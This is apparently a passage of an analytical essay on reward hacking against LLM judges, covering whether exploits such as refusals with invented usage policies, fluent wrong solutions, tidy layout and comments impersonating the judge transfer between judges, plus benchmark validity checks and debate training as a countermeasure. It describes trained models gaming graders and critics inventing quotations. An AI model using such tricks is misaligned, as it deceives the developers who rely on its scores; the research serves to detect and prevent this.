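| Training judge | Outside judge | Known connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, distilled from gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | One imitates the other | Very high scores |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled from gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI made GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b | Very high for the Llama policy, lower for two Qwen policies |
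| Qwen3-14B, trained on scores alone | gpt-oss-120b | One learned the other's scores | Collapse |
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own maths | Gemma-3-12B | None | About 67% |
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own maths | Qwen3-14B | Same family | About 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own maths | Llama-3.1-8B | None | About 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | None | 5% or a fall |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7–36% |
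| GPT-4o-mini, with rubrics | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 | Rise, then a partial fall |

Three things could explain why an outside judge sometimes gave high scores. The answers may really have improved along with the exploit. The judges may share an origin, such as a developer, training data or a teacher model. Or language models in general may share certain weaknesses as judges.

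Real improvement is the easiest explanation to check, and it accounts for part of the last row. Training against GPT-4o-mini at first produced medical answers that met more of the criteria, so three stronger judges also scored them higher. But real improvement can't explain the main cases, because the refusing policy wrote no essays and Zhou's policy gave correct answers as rarely after training as before. The pairwise policy is a less clear case. It attempted its tasks and some of its answers may have improved, but no plausible improvement would bring an 8-billion-parameter Llama model level with o3.

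### Shared origin

Models with a common origin make more of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% for guessing. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points to this average, and a shared base architecture about 8.

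A model's origin isn't always clear from its developer's name. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A team that picks its benchmark judge from another company may therefore have a less independent judge than it thinks.

Still, a shared developer predicts transfer poorly in the cases above. Zhou's wrong answers achieved a larger share of the possible gain with Google's Gemma as judge than with Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the policy's own family. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's scores for the medical policy rose, then fell late in training, even though the policy was trained against GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model.

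In Lyu and colleagues' audit of judges, Qwen3.6-35B accepted the lone brace as correct on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, which the same developer released in the same year, never accepted it under the same prompt. Weaknesses to crude exploits like this seem to be specific to individual models.

Distillation links two judges more closely than a shared developer does, and the evidence for it is better. Liu and colleagues' policies scored highest with gpt-oss-120b as the judge when their training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. It is still unclear whether the training judge inherited weaknesses or just became harder to fool. Either way, distillation from gpt-oss-120b can't directly explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled by the same answers, or why Gemma accepted a Qwen policy's bad arithmetic.

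### Weaknesses that judges have in common

Those cases require some overlap between models that nobody built to resemble each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap by refining an older measure that corrects for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the older measure gives 0.5. The refined version also counts which wrong answer each model preferred and how strongly.

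They applied it to 130 models, comparing only models of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

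This suggests how an exploit could transfer. Training pushes a policy toward mistakes that its training judge doesn't penalize, and any judge that makes similar mistakes may not penalize them either. This last step is an inference, because Goel and colleagues didn't train policies against judges with reinforcement learning.

Two studies from 2026 found that newer judges' errors overlap strongly. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known preference. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an 8% error rate, when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

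*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 5.1% of the items, but independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. About half of these shared errors were "contradiction" verdicts, though the human majority gave that label to only 16.5% of items. So the models share a bias that a policy could in principle exploit.

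Difficult questions explain little of this, since Kohli attributed only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to them, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. Faulty reference labels are a more serious objection. When a label is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and appear to share an error. By my estimate, three otherwise independent judges with Hossain and colleagues' error rate would show a correlation of about 0.3 if just 3% of the labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of flipped labels, but only on weaker open-weight judges, which make so many errors that a few bad labels hardly matter. Some of the apparent overlap in errors among the best models may therefore be correct judgments that were counted as errors because the labels were wrong.

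No one has established the cause of the rest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. It lists overly literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training among the possible reasons, but its data could not distinguish between them.

Errors overlap much less between strong and weak judges. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was 0.07. An open-weight judge was wrong on about 34% of all pairs, and on roughly 43% of those that a frontier judge got wrong. This may be why exploits learned against weak judges so often fail on stronger ones. It is less encouraging for a developer that trains against one frontier model and benchmarks with another, because errors overlap most between frontier judges.

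All these figures come from ordinary answers, not exploits. Six of Lyu and colleagues' judges scored 93–99% on normal answers to maths problems but differed widely in which empty replies they accepted. Two judges could also share few everyday errors and still both accept an invented usage policy as real. Error overlap is a reason to worry about transfer, but it can't predict how much there will be.

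There is some direct evidence that different judges share a weakness. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, found that system prompts tuned against one company's judge also raised the scores from another company's, from 7.58 to 8.07 out of 10, although accuracy on maths and reasoning stayed at 25%. They suspect that the judges gave higher scores because the layout was clearer. Headers and orderly steps usually accompany good work, so many models may have learned to score them highly.

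Whether an exploit transfers seems to depend more on the kind of exploit than on which two judges are involved. A lone brace works on one Qwen model but not on its successor. The exploits that fooled judges with no known connection to the training judge were fluent wrong solutions, tidy layout and false claims about the task, which all resemble the usual signs of a good answer. Transfer is probably stronger when the judges share an origin, especially if one was trained on the other's reasoning.

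### Why the refusals did worse on hard prompts

With GPT-4.1 judging both parts of Arena-Hard-V2, Liu and colleagues' refusing policy scored 89.6 on creative writing but 39.1 on the hard prompts. This gap still looks odd because the judge's instructions for the two parts are almost identical, except that GPT-4.1 must write its own answer first on the hard prompts.

A drop alone is not unusual, because the hard prompts also use a different baseline model and need different skills. The table compares how much several models' odds of beating the baseline fell, calculated from the scores with style control.

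| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 12.0 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 | 4.5 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 1.6 |

Of the 27 ordinary models with scores on both parts, only Gemma's odds fell further than the refusing policy's. The median model's odds fell by a factor of 1.9. Gemma's fall has an obvious explanation, since a model can write well and still be weak at code and maths. That weakness shouldn't affect a policy that refuses to try, because a refusal is no harder to write for a difficult problem than for an easy one.

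So the instruction to answer first may well have helped GPT-4.1 reject the refusals. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues print none of GPT-4.1's verdicts on this policy.

The pairwise policy's 86.2 may not contradict this, because that policy supplies a solution, and GPT-4.1 copied it as its "own" answer in the one printed verdict. A refusal gives the judge nothing to copy. The instruction could therefore protect against exploits that leave the task undone but not against those that supply an answer.

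The pairwise policy's exploit may also be stronger, or the pointwise policy may refuse less often when a prompt asks for code. If the pointwise policy's refusals win about as often on hard prompts as on creative writing, and its honest attempts win 5% of the time, refusing only 35–40% of the hard prompts would give it the score it got.

Counting the refusals would test the last possibility. To test the instructions, Liu and colleagues could ask GPT-4.1 to regrade the same answers to the hard prompts using the creative writing instructions. A score near 90 would mean that having the judge write its own answer first had protected the benchmark, and a score near 39 would point to the baseline or the policy itself.

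## What a benchmark gain shows about quality, and how to check it

For most models, a higher score on a benchmark like Arena-Hard is a sound reason to expect that people will prefer the new model, but that expectation can fail badly when an LLM judge supplied the training reward. The best argument for trusting the benchmark is its agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues reported 98.6% agreement for the original version, which suggests that it ranks models much as people do. Grading a model with it cost about $20, while Chatbot Arena uses more than 10,000 prompts per model.

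### What the agreement figure measures

Li and colleagues used 20 models that were on Chatbot Arena in April 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Llama-2-70B and Vicuna-33B. They resampled the benchmark's judgments 100 times to get a confidence interval for each model's score. They counted two models as separated if their intervals did not overlap.

Each pair of models then got a value of 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separated the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if the orders were opposite, and 0 if either ranking did not separate them. The agreement is the average over all pairs. For example, eight matching pairs, one reversed pair and one unseparated pair give (8 − 1) / 10, or 70%.

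By this definition, the agreement cannot exceed the share of pairs that the benchmark separates, which was 86.8% with style control. The reported 98.6% is higher, so the calculation must have left out some pairs, probably those that the human votes could not separate. The benchmark did very well on the remaining pairs, but the figure doesn't mean that it ordered 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

The agreement also depends on the judge. The table gives the results without style control, measured against all English votes on Chatbot Arena.

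| Benchmark judge | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 91.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the best single judge, but it ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's lower. Arena-Hard-V2 has new prompts, new baseline models and a new judge, so it would need its own comparison with human votes.

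### A model that nobody voted on

A high correlation with human votes can hide a large error on one model. Suppose a benchmark and human voters rank ten models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. An eleventh model belongs in seventh place, but an exploit lifts it to third on the benchmark. The correlation falls only to 0.91, close to the 0.93 that Li and colleagues found for the original Arena-Hard.

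A more extreme exploit would be easy to notice in such a small group. If the eleventh model belonged last but came second, the correlation would drop to 0.59, but the same error among 100 correctly ranked models would leave it at 0.94.

These examples also assume that people have voted on the model with the exploit. People don't usually vote on a newly trained policy, so the published correlation comes entirely from other models and would be the same however well or badly the new policy wrote.

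A judge that relies on clear structure and confident explanations can still rank ordinary chat models well. Li and colleagues' comparison did not test what happens when a model produces these features without a good answer. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that the error can be large by scoring 83.0 on the original Arena-Hard with one constant answer that ignored the prompts.

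How much a benchmark gain shows about quality depends on how the developer achieved it. If the developer used a larger model or better data, people will probably prefer the new model too. If the developer trained the model on rewards from an LLM judge, the model could have achieved the same gain by exploiting the judge, and the score alone can't show whether it did.

### Literary nonsense and released models

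The policies that learned exploits in these experiments were small research models. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found a related weakness in widely used models. He tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP news agency report in The Star.

Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. Heilig then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were almost meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently gave the nonsense higher ratings, even with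 their reasoning features on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower its rating.

Heilig's measurements don't explain why the models judge text as they do. AI companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work during development, and Heilig worries that this could pass the weakness from one version to the next. The weakness did persist across the versions tested, but it could also come from the text the models learned from before any judge graded them. Literary writing contains more rare words and strange images than ordinary prose, so a model could learn to associate these with quality. Human raters who liked ornate writing could have had the same effect.

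One could test these explanations by giving the same sentences to a model before and after it is trained against an LLM judge. If the model overrated the nonsense only after training, the training would be the likely cause. If it did so both times, the cause would predate that training.

*What is Good?* (2026) suggests that elaborate vocabulary may not be the main influence on every model's scores. The study degraded different features of literary texts and measured how far a DeepSeek model's quality scores fell. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only a little, while damaging sentence structure lowered them most. A second model showed the same pattern for sentence structure. The DeepSeek model may have recognised some of the texts, which would make simpler vocabulary seem less harmful than it is. The finding is compatible with Heilig's, because removing unusual words from good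 writing is a different test from adding them to a plain sentence.

Heilig's result, whatever its cause, is a reason to choose a benchmark judge carefully. If GPT-5 supplied the reward for creative writing and GPT-5.4 graded the benchmark, both would tend to overrate the same nonsense. A policy that learned to write that nonsense could then raise both its reward and its benchmark score.

After Heilig published a similar experiment, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognise them. If so, a good result on those phrases would no longer show that the weakness was gone, and a fair test would need new phrases.

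### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to read some of the answers. It works best on prompts where the trained model won and the starting model lost, since the gain came from those. A random sample also helps estimate how common an exploit is. If 5% of the answers contain it, reading 59 random answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Liu and colleagues found that a refusal or an invented set of rules is obvious to anyone who reads it.

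Quick reading is much less reliable for answers that attempt the task. A reader could easily miss a wrong sum in the last line of a fluent solution, and few people can spot a medical error without training. Quick reading can rule out a crude exploit that affects many answers, but it can't show that the answers are correct.

For some tasks, a developer can check correctness directly by running programs against tests or by searching responses for a known answer, as Su did with SimpleQA. A developer could also run the answers to Arena-Hard-V2's coding prompts and compare the results with the judge's verdicts. The pairwise policy's winning script would have failed immediately when run.

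If the judge's scores rise while correctness stays flat, the model has probably become more convincing without becoming better at the task. But correctness doesn't capture all of quality, since a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program that passes its tests can be hard to maintain. A developer also can't learn much from maths or code results about whether the model now writes better essays.

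For essays, the next step is to regrade the same answers with a judge from another developer. The new judge should also grade answers from the starting model and several ordinary models, because judges can differ in strictness and accuracy. For example, the original judge might give the starting model 20 and the trained model 90, while the new judge gives them 25 and 30. If the two judges score the ordinary models similarly, most of the gain depends on the original judge.

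If the new judge also gives the trained model 90, the answers may be better or both judges may have the same weakness. Adding more judges helps less than it would if they were independent, because their errors overlap. Changing the instructions can reveal more, for example if the new judge is asked to list factual errors instead of using the original criteria. On tasks with a short, definite result, the judge can also solve the problem itself before seeing the model's answer.

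A more targeted test is to edit the answers and have the original judge grade them again. For the refusing policy, one could delete everything after the false ending, leaving only the refusal. If the score collapsed, the deleted text must have produced the original score. For the pairwise policy, one could delete the altered request and the repeated closing lines but keep the script. This takes more work than changing the judge, because someone has to identify the suspicious text and make sure the edits leave the actual answer intact.

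Deleting text can't correct mistakes, unlike having a model rewrite the answers. Making similar deletions in the starting model's answers would show how much the score falls just because answers become shorter. But the test works only if the exploit can be separated from the answer. A wrong solution with plausible working, for example, may have no suspicious passage to delete.

### Human ratings

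Blind human rating is the most expensive of these checks, but it comes closest to measuring what Arena-Hard is supposed to predict. Raters see answers from the trained model and another model in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, because labels can change their judgment. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a bias in how both people and AI models evaluate literary style when they have information about its author.

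It takes few ratings to expose a large false gain. A model with a true win rate of 90% would win ten or fewer of 20 comparisons less than once in 100,000 tries, so if the refusing policy lost most of 20 comparisons, its high score on creative writing would be very hard to defend. Checking a small gain takes far more ratings, because estimating a win rate near 50% to within about five points, with 95% confidence, requires almost 400 independent comparisons.

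People can be misled too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jiaxin Wen and others (2025) showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. Length and formatting also affect human votes, so Chatbot Arena introduced style control for its rankings. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in Heilig's study, told AFP it was not clear that people differ much from language models in this respect.

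Even when raters aren't misled about the facts, their preferences may not reflect the quality a developer wants. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) compared ten human-written stories from a flash fiction competition with ten that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. People who did not know the stories' origin recognised the GPT-4o stories as kitschy, even when they liked them better. Asking only which story people preferred would not have revealed this.

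These problems are good reasons to design the ratings carefully, but human raters still aren't interchangeable with an LLM judge. If people supplied no reward during training, the policy couldn't learn directly what fools them. Some exploits could still work on people because they resemble good answers, so raters need enough time and the right tools. Someone rating a script should run it, and someone rating medical advice should have medical training. It also helps to ask raters separately whether the answer is correct, whether it does what the user asked, and whether they like it.

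### An opponent in training

All these checks look for exploits that training has already produced. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead changed the training to make exploits less rewarding. They used debate, in which an opponent criticises the policy's answer before the judge rules on it.

The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on competition maths problems with known answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and solved about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below this level but soon overtook it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the policy it was grading.

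In each debate, the policy first acts as solver and writes a solution. The same model then acts as critic and writes a short critique of it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample eight verdicts from the judge. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles, so the critic can adapt when the solver finds a new way to persuade the judge.

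Kenton and colleagues compared debate to both ordinary training against the same judge and training on the correct answers. In the runs with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Its two-point advantage is modest when the runs are compared at their peaks, but the difference grew much larger afterward. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but fell with the judge alone even as the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the judge-only run, so comparing the peaks understates the practical benefit of debate.

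In the ordinary run, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, an exploit that resembled the refusing policy's self-assessment. About 90% of its answers contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, solutions from late in training did not contain these comments, although some still relied on shortcuts or declared the problem faulty.

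Held-out problems did not reveal the exploit, because the false rise in reward appeared on them too. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was smaller in runs that used an LLM judge than in runs that used the correct answers. A developer who took a small gap as a sign of healthy training would have mistaken the LLM-judge runs for the healthier ones.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a quarter for debate because training two roles was less stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The policy therefore learned more slowly, which could have delayed reward hacking even if the critiques had no effect. An ordinary run with the same learning rate and number of solver updates would show how much of the stability came from debate. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

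A test with a weaker judge provides some evidence that the debate itself matters. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem alone. Its verdicts stayed accurate for longer with one critique than with none, and letting the solver reply worked better still. With the reply, the policy's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with one critique. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

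Some simpler changes did not help. Reward hacking began sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, which is further evidence against pairwise judging as a safeguard. In early experiments, a critic that did not learn during training did no better than the judge alone, so the critic apparently has to keep learning as the solver does.

### When the critic fools the judge

Training the critic creates a new opportunity for reward hacking, because the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, which shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that accuracy also collapsed in these runs.

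The successful runs therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. This kept the critic from winning through length, but it can prevent it from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

Training did not make the critic honest, even with a word limit. One version of its instructions included confirming correct solutions, but training overrode this because the critic received no reward for agreeing. It learned to point out real gaps, but also to object to harmless ambiguities in the problem. Against the weaker judge, it often invented quotations from the solution.

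Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle, because developers keep only the solver after training. A solver that must withstand unfair attacks may learn to write clearer solutions. But if the judge accepts false criticism too often, training penalizes correct answers. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and others, who also trained debaters on maths. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That study used an easier dataset and a policy that could already solve most of it, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

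Nobody has yet shown that the benefit extends to essays or advice. A critic could have pointed out that the refusing policy hadn't written the essay the user asked for, and the judge might then have rejected the refusal. But a critic could also invent rules, and an essay has no final result to settle the dispute. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble recognising persuasive but unsound arguments on such tasks than in maths.

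Measuring success would be harder too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b this way, and their policies learned to produce answers that it scored too highly. A test of debate on essays would therefore also need blind human ratings, at least for a sample of the answers.
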